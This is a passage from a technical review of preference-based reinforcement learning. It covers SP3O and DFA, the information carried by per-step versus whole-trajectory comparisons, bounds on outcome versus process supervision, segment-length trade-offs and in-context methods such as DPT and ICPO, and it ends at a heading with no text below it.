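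The paper nonetheless tests trajectory labels in a highly random 5×5 grid. About half the squares hold a random reward, which may be negative, and 40% of the agent's moves go opposite to the direction it chose. Over 20-step episodes, DFA learned faster than a policy trained on a reward model and came close to one trained on the true reward. It also beat online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy, and ZPG, which estimates how to improve a policy by comparing it with slightly altered copies. The researchers had to write their own version of ZPG and could not get it to work well.

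DFA's result against the reward model is less impressive once labels are counted. The paper matches the methods by the number of steps taken in the grid. According to its listed settings, the reward model learned from 5,000 pairs of trajectories, or 10,000 in a second version, whereas DFA could use up to 100,000. The main test also labeled each pair by a majority vote of 500 simulated judges, which removes most of the noise. A trajectory whose return is higher by only 0.1 wins 52% of single votes but about 87% of these majority votes. The researchers report a similar pattern with fewer judges, including a single judge on a 20×20 grid.

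In tests of the per-step loss, DFA learned Q-values from rewards, used them to decide which of two actions was better, and trained its policy on the resulting labels. It matched or beat SAC on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, and learned a hill-climbing task on which SAC failed. This shows that a policy can improve from rankings of action pairs alone when those rankings come from good estimates of the actions' values.

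### SP3O

Assmus and colleagues designed SP3O for random transitions and for segments that start in different states. It assumes that a judge adds up the rewards before a segment's last step and then forecasts how well the current policy will do from there. It trains neither a reward model nor a value function. Each round has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the policy, the reference, acts for several episodes. The program cuts the trajectories into segments of L steps and pairs them at random.
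2. Judges compare each pair M times. If a share p of the answers favours the first segment, the program estimates the gap between the two scores as D = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. The learner uses these gaps to estimate how changes to the policy would affect its expected return, and updates the policy several times.
4. The updated policy becomes the new reference.

The second step inverts the logistic function to convert the share of answers favouring the first segment into D, the size of that segment's advantage. If the share is 73%, D is about 1. DPO has to infer these sizes from the pattern of wins across many pairs.

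The third step has to correct for the fact that the reference policy, not the new one, produced the segments. SP3O multiplies D by an *importance weight*, which for the first segment is the product over its steps of

π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)

The second segment gets a similar weight, based on the policy from the previous update. A segment's probability also depends on the transition probabilities, but these are the same for every policy and cancel in the ratio, so the learner can handle random transitions without knowing them. However, small changes in the policy multiply over the steps of a segment. If the new policy makes each action 10% more likely, the weight is 6.7 for a 20-step segment and 117 for a 50-step one. To keep the estimates stable, SP3O limits the credit for moving any step's ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2.

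Assmus and colleagues prove that the direction of improvement estimated from segments is, on average, the same as for the full return if the current policy is the reference and the judge's forecasts are correct. Luck averages out because a segment influences the policy in proportion to D. With exact gaps, the lottery ticket that the DPO-trained policy wrongly avoided would contribute 99 when it wins and −1 when it loses, or 9 on average, so the policy would learn to buy it.

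However, a limited number of answers can't measure such a large gap. If all 50 judges agree, D is infinite and the program has to cap it. Counting a unanimous vote as 49 to 1 gives a gap of 3.9, so the average for the ticket becomes 0.1 × 3.9 − 0.9 × 1, or about −0.5. The policy would then learn to avoid the ticket. In the experiments, the researchers made the simulated judges' votes less one-sided by multiplying the gaps by 0.1 or 0.01 before turning them into probabilities.

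### What the repeated queries cost

In the robot experiments, SP3O trained each policy with 100 updates, each using 10 new trajectories. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, and the researchers gave SP3O enough segment pairs to show the judge the same number of steps as those 45 pairs contain. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, that makes 2,250 segment pairs per update. At 50 answers per pair, one training run uses 11.25 million answers, which would take people more than 9,000 hours at 3 seconds each. The online DPO and P3O runs used 225,000 answers each, but these compared whole trajectories, which take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues' reward model needed only 700 human labels per robot task.

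Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and suggest using AI judges or a learned model of the judge. A learned model would reduce the number of labels needed, but, like a reward model, it could overfit or be exploited.

P3O, one of the three competing methods, uses a similar importance-weighted loss on whole trajectories. The researchers trained all four methods on three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting, and measured how the final reward per step changed as episodes got longer.

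| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| Half-cheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, SP3O beat the other methods on all three robots with at least one of the segment lengths tried (5, 20 and 50 steps). The best length could differ between robots, so a user would have to choose one. SP3O's judge was a program that used the rewards the agent actually collected after each segment as its forecast, which a person watching only the segment would not know. The experiments did not include a reward model, so they can't show whether avoiding one helped.

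In a second test, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model from 2021, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared whole continuations. A toxicity classifier labeled each pair only once, and SP3O used the winner without estimating the gap between the two. For the same amount of drift from the original model, SP3O produced less toxic text than online DPO and about the same as P3O. Lengthening the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens reduced the number of training steps SP3O needed to lower toxicity but increased the number for the other methods. SP3O can therefore work without repeated queries, at least when a classifier labels pairs consistently.

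### How the assumptions compare with those of a reward model

Training without a reward model requires different assumptions about the judge. The table lists the conditions under which each method's labels lead to the right policy in principle, given enough data.

| Method | What the judge must score | Can starting states differ? | Can transitions be random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Usually partial return | Yes | Yes |
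| DPO loss on trajectories | Return | No | No |
| Contrastive preference learning | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| DFA, per-step labels | Long-run value of each action | No, both actions share a state | Yes |
| DFA, trajectory labels | Return | No | No |
| SP3O | Rewards so far plus the current policy's prospects | Yes | Yes |

Contrastive preference learning and the per-step version of DFA need labels that already reflect the result of planning. In their simulated tests, Gong and colleagues instead label segments by total reward, but still train with the regret-based loss. They justify this because, they argue, the advantage is a reshaped version of the reward and leads to the same policy. This is true for an algorithm that maximises the reshaped reward over the whole future, but theirs only copies preferred behaviour and avoids the rest. It can therefore learn to favour actions that raise reward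 within the segment but reduce it by more afterwards.

Knox and colleagues showed that a reward model usually still works when trained on regret labels. Hejna and colleagues point out that P-IQL should even benefit from these labels, which makes it more impressive that their own method outperforms P-IQL when labels are dense.

A reward also stays useful when the environment changes. If the door a robot has learned to open becomes heavier, a reward for opening it still describes the goal, and the robot can practise again without new labels. A policy trained directly on comparisons encodes only the actions that worked on the old door. SP3O would need new comparisons from its judges, and contrastive preference learning would need new, labelled recordings of the heavier door being opened.

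## How much per-step and whole-trajectory labels tell the learner

A 100-step episode can yield 100 per-step labels, while a pair of such episodes yields only one trajectory label. But the trajectory label depends on every decision on which the two episodes differ, and each per-step label concerns only one decision, so per-step labels are not necessarily the better choice.

### Information in a single label

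The simplest task for comparing the two kinds of label has H separate two-way choices. At each step one action adds 1 to the return and the other adds 0, and no choice affects what happens later. The two actions therefore differ by 1 in immediate reward, return and advantage, so it doesn't matter which of these three quantities the judge scores. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner has to estimate how much the good action adds to the return at each step.

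*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. The information from independent labels adds up, and a good estimate has a standard error of about one over the square root of the total. For a Bradley–Terry label, the information about the difference in scores is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first option wins. A per-step label has P = 0.73, so it provides 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, of information about the score difference at its own step and none about the other steps.

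Two trajectories of random actions agree at any given step half the time, and the label then carries nothing about that step. When they differ, the other steps add a random gap of their own. If that gap is large, the judge's answer is nearly certain and one step hardly affects it. The information on step h is therefore

I = ½ × average of P(1 − P) over pairs that differ at step h

This is 0.068 for H = 10 and 0.027 for H = 100, and close to 0.28/√H for long episodes. These figures assume the values of the other steps are known. A learner that must estimate all the steps together gets the equivalent of 0.061 and 0.024. The table uses these lower figures, and its last four rows give roughly what the learner needs to estimate every step's value with a standard error of 0.2.

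| | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Information on each step, one trajectory labelled at every step | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Information on each step, one comparison of two trajectories | 0.061 | 0.024 |
| Per-step labels needed | 1,270 | 12,700 |
| Trajectory labels needed | 410 | 1,060 |
| Trajectories viewed for per-step labels | 127 | 127 |
| Trajectories viewed for trajectory labels | 820 | 2,110 |

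Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories takes fewer labels than learning from per-step labels, but more trajectories. Both differences grow with the length of the episode. At 100 steps, trajectory comparisons require about a twelfth as many labels and 17 times as many trajectories. A project with slow, expensive robots and patient judges should therefore use per-step labels, and one with a fast simulator and few judges should use trajectory comparisons. The saving in judges' time is smaller than the saving in labels, because a pair of whole trajectories takes longer to judge than a single step.

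A learner that can choose which trajectories to compare can pick two that differ at only one step. The comparison then carries 0.197 of information about that step, as much as a per-step label.

Some methods try to get per-step labels from trajectory labels without any such arrangement. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies with unreliable feedback, assumes that the winning trajectory's action at each step is probably better than the loser's action at the same step. In the two-way choices, the winner's action is better at 64% of the steps where the trajectories differ when H is 10, but at only about 55% when H is 100. In most real tasks, the two robots will also have reached different states, so their actions at the same step are not alternatives to each other.

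*PAWS* identifies a related weakness in methods that fit a score to whole segments or trajectories and then train the policy on the score's value at each step. The fit constrains only the sum of the per-step values, so the individual values can be unreliable. *PAWS* instead updates the policy with advantages computed for whole segments, which keeps policy training consistent with how the score was fit.

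### If longer episodes are harder to judge

The comparison so far assumes that a judge is as reliable over 100 steps as over one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference in return by a reliability parameter β, as B-Pref does for its simulated teachers. The information from one label then becomes β²P(1 − P), where P also depends on β. A less reliable judge is more likely to err on any pair, but when the difference in return is large, its answers are also less predictable and so can be more informative.

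If each step a person watches adds an independent error of the same size, the noise grows with the square root of the trajectory's length H, so β = 1/√H. A trajectory label then gives 0.011 of information about each step for H = 10 and 0.0011 for H = 100. Summed over the steps, that is about 0.11 at either length, which is less than the 0.197 from one per-step label. If the noise instead grows in proportion to the length, the sum is 0.012 for H = 10 and 0.0013 for H = 100. Under both assumptions, a per-step label gives more information than a trajectory label, both about a single step and in total.

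A label on a 100-step trajectory carries more information than a label on a single step unless the judge of trajectories is at least about seven times as noisy as the judge of steps. For 10-step trajectories, the threshold is a little over two times.

Per-step judges may be noisier, however, because they often have to foresee what an action will lead to. A per-step judge with β = 0.5 supplies only 0.059 per label. Researchers disagree about which task is easier for people. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that comparisons within a state can be easy to collect, since in a video game the judge may need to see only one frame instead of a whole video, whereas *RoDiF* calls labels for individual control steps laborious. Neither supports its view with measurements of how human error varies with length, although the calculation shows that the choice between the two labels depends on this.

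### Step rewards against outcomes

Research on language models brought attention to a similar choice between *process supervision*, which is feedback on each step, and *outcome supervision*, which is feedback on the end result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. Marking every step takes a lot of human effort, and by 2025 other researchers were training strong reasoning models on outcomes alone.

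Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome supervision is inherently harder to learn from. Their learner has a fixed set of n trajectories, each with its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose sums best match the recorded totals, writes that candidate's rewards next to the steps, and hands the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability, the error this introduces into a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

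√(H³ C log(number of candidates) / n)

C measures coverage. For each state and action, we can divide how often the policy visits that state and takes that action by how often the behaviour policy does, and C is the largest of these ratios. With random data in the two-way choices, C is at most 2, because the behaviour policy takes each action half the time. Earlier analyses of learning from preferences often relied on the same ratio for whole trajectories. Here that ratio is 2ᴴ, or 1,024 for 10 steps, because any particular sequence of actions appears on average once in 2ᴴ trajectories.

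The smaller ratio is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. For example, the rewards might be too high before some state and too low after it, so that the totals still match. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it, so the data combines different beginnings with different endings. An error that varied from one beginning to another would therefore make some of the totals wrong. A constant error before the state and an equal and opposite one after it can go undetected, but these also cancel for any new policy that passes through the state.

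Jia and colleagues conclude that the gap between per-step and whole-trajectory supervision is at most polynomial in the horizon H, provided the data cover the relevant states and actions. A polynomial gap can still be large, since H³ is a million for a 100-step episode. The simple version of the method also needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose, while a pessimistic version needs data that cover only the best policy.

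### The price of one number per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined more precisely how the number of trajectories needed grows with H. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and H, Jia and colleagues' bound implies that order H⁵C/ε² trajectories are enough to come within ε of the best return. Ren and Xie's algorithm fits the rewards and values together, with pessimism about poorly covered behaviour, and reduces this to order H⁴C/ε². They prove that some tasks require order H⁴/ε², so no algorithm can improve on this power of H in general.

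Their hard task is again the set of H two-way choices, with rewards of (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2 for a small Δ. The transitions are deterministic and the data cover both actions equally well, so the difficulty comes from the label rather than from exploration or coverage. The label is always either 0 or H and matches the return only on average, with a variance of about H²/4. Detecting a gap of Δ under noise of variance v takes roughly v/Δ² trajectories. A loss of ε spread over H steps corresponds to a Δ of about ε/H, so the learner needs roughly H⁴/ε² trajectories.

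The same task would take fewer trajectories if the labels were less noisy. If the label were the sum of H separate rewards, each with its own independent noise, its variance would be about H/4, and on the order of H³/ε² trajectories would be enough. If the learner saw each of those noisy rewards separately, on the order of H²/ε² would be enough. Seeing only the total therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed in this task by a factor of H when the noise comes from the steps, and by H² when the label is all or nothing.

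Ren and Xie compare their H⁴ with an earlier lower bound of order H³ for data with numerical step rewards, and attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H numbers into one. The lower bound doesn't show that H³ is enough with step rewards, since the true requirement might be higher. But the two-way choices do show that seeing each step's reward can save a factor of H or more.

### From numbers to preferences

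Both papers extend their results to trajectory comparisons made by a Bradley–Terry judge. Ren and Xie say their guarantee keeps the same leading dependence on the horizon "up to preference-model constants". These constants grow very fast with the range of returns.

The one that matters most is α, which is γ²/2 times the smallest value that P(1 − P) can take for any two returns between 0 and H. Here γ is the judge's reliability, the same quantity as β above. The number of comparisons in the guarantee is proportional to 1 + 1/α, and for large γH

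1/α ≈ (2/γ²) exp(γH)

With γ = 1, the factor 1/α multiplies the requirement by about 44,000 for H = 10 and by 5 × 10⁴³ for H = 100. A less decisive judge (smaller γ) doesn't eliminate this increase, because α also contains γ², which shrinks as γ does. For any γ, 1/α is at least about 4.5H², so the guarantee for preferences is of order H⁶ at best, compared with H⁴ for numerical returns.

Jia and colleagues' version has a similar factor. If V is the largest possible return, their error bound contains exp(2V), so the number of comparisons needed has a factor of exp(4V), which is about 55 for V = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁷ for V = 10. They regard this exponential growth as inherent to the Bradley–Terry model rather than a weakness of their proof.

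That is true in the worst case. If every recorded pair has a gap of 10, the judge errs about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the labels show which trajectory is better but almost nothing about the size of the gap. The calculated loss of information is much milder for random pairs. When H is 100, their returns typically differ by about 7 rather than 100, and some pairs are close. The information on each step then falls only in proportion to 1/√H. The exponential factor is mainly a concern when the data contain no close pairs.

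Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that collects its own data. If a single mixture of states and actions would cover every policy reasonably well, their algorithm needs at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. It also works with comparisons, but then needs more episodes, depending on how reliable the judge is. The algorithm has to fit the reward and the action values together. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that fits the reward first, and only then decides where to explore, gets stuck where it gathers no useful data, so no number of episodes is enough.

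### Where outcomes are not enough

In some tasks, a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct. A proof is one example, and a chain of 100 steps that are each correct 99% of the time is fully correct only 37% of the time. Ren and Xie studied a task of this kind with H two-way choices, where a trajectory scores 1 if every action is right and 0 otherwise. In random data, only one trajectory in 2ᴴ succeeds, and the others all receive the same label. Any offline learner therefore needs on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories to do well, even though the transitions are deterministic and C is at most 2. For 20 steps, it needs at least 262,000 trajectories to bring the expected loss below 1/8. Comparisons would not help, because nearly every pair consists of two failures.

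A learner can solve this task from per-step labels, but only if the judge knows enough. If play is optimal after the first action, the right first action leads to a score of 1 and the wrong one to 0, so a judge who compares actions by optimal advantage prefers the right one 73% of the time. A judge who expects the agent to continue at random sees a difference of only 1/2ᴴ⁻¹, about two in a million for 20 steps, and so prefers each action about half the time.

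Chen and colleagues found that learning from only an episode's total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even in a task with just two steps. In their task, the learner knows the transitions, and the rewards depend on d numerical features through a fixed nonlinear function. With step rewards, order d²/ε² episodes are enough, but with only the total, the number needed grows exponentially with d. Having only the total makes the task as hard as a bandit in which an action gives no reward unless it points close enough to a hidden direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. This is consistent with their guarantee for well-covered tasks, which depends on coverage and not on how simple the reward function is.

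A later result concerns long chains in which later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that the information the final result carries about a step shrinks by at least a constant factor η with each step that follows. With n labelled outcomes, a learner can therefore assess steps only up to a certain distance from the end, roughly

log(n × signal strength) / log(1/η)

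In one of Emadi's examples, a factory tests 10,000 semiconductor wafers after a 50-stage process, and the signal strength is 0.2. If η is 0.85, the limit is about 47 stages, so the final tests can't reveal which of the earliest stages went wrong. If η is 0.9, the limit is 72 stages and final tests are enough. At η = 0.85, testing ten times as many wafers would extend the limit by only 14 stages. Emadi suggests that this decay explains why value networks trained on the outcomes of long reasoning chains tend to predict nearly the same value for every early step.

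Jia and colleagues' result does not apply here because, as Emadi points out, the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the horizon. If the signal fades because later steps erase the difference between a good start and a bad one, the start hardly affects success under the policy that collected the data. The lost signal matters in practice when a better policy would preserve that difference, because the data then contain little evidence that the early decision is worth getting right.

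### What these theorems mean by process supervision

In the papers by Jia, Ren, Chen and their colleagues, process supervision means that the data include the numerical reward of every step. A per-step preference based on optimal advantage, by contrast, doesn't include magnitudes but already reflects the result of planning. The theorems therefore don't bound how much better per-step preferences can be than trajectory preferences. Answering that question requires direct comparisons, such as the in-context experiments of Dong and colleagues.

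One of Jia and colleagues' results does concern advantages. If a learner treats the advantage function of any policy as the reward for each step and maximises the total over the episode, it finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. The policy that defines the advantages does not have to be a good one. For policies π and μ that start in the same state,

return of π − return of μ = expected sum of μ's advantages along π's trajectories

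The return of μ is fixed, so maximising the right-hand side also maximises the return of π. This extends Knox and colleagues' result for the optimal advantage and relaxes the requirement that somebody already know the best policy.

The learner must maximise the whole sum of advantages. In the earlier example, A gives a reward of 1 now, while B gives nothing now but lets the agent collect 5 later. Suppose μ always picks A, and after B would collect the 5 only one time in ten. B's advantage is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a learner that takes the action with the higher advantage picks A. But collecting the 5 after B has an advantage of 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The advantages for B followed by collecting the 5 therefore sum to 4, against 0 for A, so a learner that maximises the sum picks B.

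Action values do not have this property, although developers of language models have used them in the same way. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and another gives no reward but leads to a step that always gives 0.6. The second action and the step after it each have an action value of 0.6, so the sum counts the same reward twice and comes to 1.2. A learner that maximises summed action values therefore takes the second action and receives 0.6 instead of 1. If μ takes the first action, the advantages are 0 for the first action and −0.4 for the second, and they lead to the right decision.

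A comparison of two actions in one state can't distinguish action values from advantages, because the two differ only by the value of the state, which cancels. Per-step preferences therefore leave an unknown constant in each state's advantages. A learner that knows the policy μ can find this constant, because μ's advantages must average to zero over its own actions in every state.

### How long a segment should be

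Segments are a compromise between single steps and whole trajectories. In the two-way choices, cutting a pair of random 100-step trajectories into ten pairs of 10-step segments raises the information about each step from 0.027 to 0.068. The judge watches the same amount of behaviour but gives ten labels instead of one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds a much larger benefit in the worst case. Its learner receives feedback on each of m segments in an episode. When the feedback is a yes-or-no label drawn with a logistic probability, the upper and lower bounds on the reward lost during learning both contain the factor

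exp(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward for a step. For a 24-step episode with rewards of up to 1, the factor is about 163,000 for a single segment, 20 for four segments and 1.6 for single steps. When the feedback is the numerical sum of each segment's rewards, the number of segments makes almost no difference. The loss comes from squeezing a large number into a yes or no, much as it did in the constants for preferences.

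*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied the number of segments per episode from 1 to 24. Shorter segments reduced the loss substantially with yes-or-no feedback, but changed it only mildly with summed rewards. For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths worked best, and having one very long segment was especially harmful. Emadi similarly concludes that if every stage of a long process blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best for the stage that is hardest to assess.

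These results favour the shortest possible segments, but they assume feedback on nothing except the rewards inside the segment. If actions have delayed effects and the judge has to forecast them, short segments make the label depend more on the forecast. Assmus and colleagues analyse this trade-off for SP3O, whose judges add a forecast of the current policy's prospects to the rewards they have seen. If the judge watches N steps for each policy update, in segments of L steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

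(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

where γ is now the discount factor and ν is the largest error in the judge's forecast. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer of them. The second shrinks with L because the forecast concerns a later, more heavily discounted future. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, where the highest possible value is 20, the bound gives:

| Segment length | Forecast term | Total, N = 2,500 | Total, N = 10,000 |
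|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 steps | 1.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 50 steps | 0.4 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

The best of these lengths is 20 steps with the smaller budget and 50 with the larger one. More data reduce the first term but not the second, so a learner with a large budget can use longer segments. The bound assumes that the learner can average the judge's numerical scores. It does not account for the information lost when the learner sees only which segment the judge preferred, which is a further reason to keep segments short.

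Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on the simulated half-cheetah with 1,000-step episodes. They tried eight segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six budgets from one-sixteenth to twice that of their main experiment, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

The experiment does not show that forecast errors were the reason. The simulated judge used the reward the agent later collected as its forecast. This is correct on average, so the errors should largely cancel over many segments. If a person misjudged the same situations every time, their errors would not cancel, and they might need longer segments than the simulation suggests.

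## Transformers that adapt to a new task from comparisons

The methods described so far learn one task at a time, and most of them need new labels and more training if the goal changes. *In-context reinforcement learning* instead trains a transformer on data from many related tasks, then keeps its weights fixed. To act in a new task, the transformer reads some data from that task, called the *context dataset*, as part of its input, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. Dong and colleagues' transformers read comparisons, but they build on earlier methods whose context datasets contain rewards.

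### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks. They saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last competent ones. The transformer then learned to predict each action from everything before it, by minimising

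loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the history so far, and the sum runs over all steps of all tasks.

Although this loss does not favor high rewards, it trains the network to predict the actions of an agent that keeps improving over each history. The network can only predict the next action well by inferring what the agent has learned so far. On a new task, the context starts empty. The transformer acts, adds each step to its context, and drops the oldest steps when the context is full. Its behaviour improves from one episode to the next while its weights stay fixed.

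Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, a transformer trained only on expert trajectories, which contain no improvement to imitate, failed to explore or learn in most environments. In the second, which varied the context length, learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

The transformer can even learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, so each episode in the training data was ten episodes of learning ahead of the one before. The transformer learned to improve in similarly large steps. However, the method needs a lot of data, and the researchers collected 2,000 complete learning histories even for small grid tasks. Tasks with long episodes also need very long contexts.

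### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from examples with three parts:

1. A context dataset D of n transitions from one task, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Any policy can collect it, including a random one.
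2. A query state s, chosen independently of D.
3. The optimal action a* in s for that task.

The network minimises

loss = −Σⱼ log π(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where Dⱼ contains the first j transitions of D. Because the sum covers every j from 1 to n, the network learns to answer from a little data as well as from a lot.

DPT can work offline or online in a new task. Offline, it reads a fixed dataset and takes the action with the highest probability in each state. Online, it starts with an empty dataset, samples actions from its predicted probabilities, and adds each finished episode to the context.

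Lee, Xie and colleagues tested DPT in Darkroom, the 10×10 grid with a hidden goal that Dong and colleagues later used. They trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Given random trajectories with an average return of 1.1, DPT averaged 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random contexts because it learns to improve somewhat on the behaviour in its context, whereas DPT is trained to predict the optimal action however bad the context is.

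DPT's main drawback is that its training target requires knowing the optimal action in every training task. Labels from agents trained with a standard algorithm worked almost as well, but getting them still requires solving each training task first.

### Reading DPT as sampling from a posterior

Suppose every square in Darkroom is equally likely to be the goal, and the context shows visits to 40 squares without a reward. The goal must be one of the other 60. The optimal policy that provides the training labels moves up or down until it reaches the goal's row, then moves sideways. If 45 of the 60 remaining squares are in higher rows than the agent, the label is "up" in 75% of training examples like this one, so the loss is lowest when the network gives "up" a probability of 0.75.

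Sampling from this output is equivalent to picking one of the 60 squares at random and taking the best action for that goal. This is one step of *posterior sampling*, an established method that draws a task from the probability distribution over tasks given the data, acts optimally for that task, and then updates the distribution. It needs no separate exploration rule, because an uncertain agent tries different goals in different episodes.

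The equivalence does not hold over several steps. Posterior sampling keeps the same goal for a whole episode, but a network that samples afresh at each step may move up and then back down. Lee, Xie and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for a modified DPT, which also reads the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as optimal. After a first move up, it rules out goals in the starting row or below. If this network fits its training distribution exactly, its trajectories have the same distribution as those of posterior sampling. The DPT in their Darkroom experiments lacks the extra input, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

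For tasks with S states and A actions, the theorem limits the total expected loss over K episodes to roughly the order of

C H^(3/2) S √(AK)

The loss per episode therefore falls as K grows. C is the largest ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in pretraining. A held-out goal has a pretraining probability of zero, so no finite C exists. An exact posterior sampler that had learned from the 80 training goals would assign zero probability to the other 20. DPT's success on those goals must come from how the network generalises, which the theorem does not cover.

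The theorem also requires that the actions in the context depend only on data the collector has already seen, not on hidden knowledge of the task. If this holds, it doesn't matter which algorithm collected the contexts, provided the contexts cover the same possibilities. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats DPT as one case of a general scheme for supervised pretraining, reaches the same conclusion about the behaviour DPT should learn. Expert data break this condition because an agent that walks straight to a corner reveals the goal before any reward arrives, and a network trained on such contexts learns to use that clue.

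### Contexts made of comparisons

Dong and colleagues replace the rewards in the context with preferences. They describe this as the first step towards in-context reinforcement learning without rewards, although a simpler version already existed. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, trained a transformer that adapts to a user's feedback, but in a bandit setting, where a choice does not affect the next situation. Dong and colleagues study tasks with many steps and use two formats. The per-step context is

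Dᴵ = {s₁, (a₁, a₁′, y₁), …, s_H, (a_H, a_H′, y_H)}

where the label yₕ records which of the two actions is better in state sₕ. The trajectory context is

Dᵀ = {ξ, ξ′, y}

where ξ and ξ′ are two complete sequences of states and actions, and y records which is better.

In the Darkroom experiments, a program builds the per-step context by drawing one action from a random policy and another from a policy that mixes optimal and random moves. It then applies a Bradley–Terry model to the two actions' optimal advantages. While the goal is within reach, the optimal advantage is 0 for a move towards it, −1 for standing still and −2 for a move away. For trajectory contexts, the program runs the mixed policy twice and compares the two returns.

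After each per-step comparison, the agent takes the preferred action. In a deterministic grid, the next state usually shows which action won, even without the label, and the path tends to move towards the goal. The trajectory contexts contain similar clues because the policy that generated them sometimes acts optimally. These datasets violate the condition in the DPT theorem, and a transformer can learn about the task from how the program collected the data as well as from the preferences.

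Dong and colleagues argue that their approach needs about as many labels as ordinary preference learning, spread over many tasks, but their experiments used far more. With 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps for each training goal, the per-step data contain 100,000 labels per goal, or 8 million for 80 goals. The trajectory data contain 5,000 labels per goal, compared with the 700 human labels that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot task. A program supplied the Darkroom labels, so the experiments don't show that people could supply enough for pretraining.

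### DP²T: preferences as input, optimal actions as targets

The Decision Preference Pretrained Transformer, or DP²T, changes only what DPT reads. It minimises

loss = −Σ log π(a* | s, D)

where D is now a per-step or trajectory context. Dong and colleagues present it as a diagnostic baseline. If it works, the contexts contain enough information to act on, whether or not anyone can train such a network without optimal actions.

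For example, a new Darkroom task might have its goal in column 8, row 9, which no training task used. In the per-step version, DP²T reads a context of 100 states, each with two actions and a label. The agent then starts an episode from some square. At each step, the network receives the current square and the same context, and samples an action. The agent receives no signal indicating whether it has reached the goal, and it collects no further data.

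In the trajectory version, the network receives two paths and one label. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one of 100 squares takes about 6.6 bits. Most of what the network can learn about the goal must therefore come from the paths, for example from a square where both agents spent a lot of time.

### ICPO: training on the per-step labels

In-Context Preference Optimisation (ICPO) needs neither rewards nor optimal actions. It starts from a score A(s, a | D), which a transformer could fit to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. Because the transformer takes the context D as input, it can produce different scores for different tasks. A single network can therefore use what the tasks have in common, which separate models fitted to a few labels each could not do.

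ICPO never actually fits this score. It applies the same substitution as DPO, replacing the score with the policy's log-probability. If the reference policy is uniform, it drops out, leaving

loss = −Σ log logistic(β [log π(a⁺ | s, D) − log π(a⁻ | s, D)])

where a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ the rejected one. Apart from the context D, this is the contrastive loss of Hejna and colleagues for segments of one step. The version that Dong and colleagues use multiplies the second logarithm by a weight λ between 0 and 1.

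In the new task, ICPO reads the same per-step context as DP²T and chooses actions in the same way, but the two networks are trained toward different policies. Once the context makes the goal clear, DP²T should always take an optimal action. The unweighted ICPO loss instead leads to action probabilities proportional to exp(A*/β). If two of the five actions bring the agent closer to the goal, ICPO takes one of those two only 76% of the time when β = 1, and 92% of the time when β = 0.5.

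### Errors in the printed derivation

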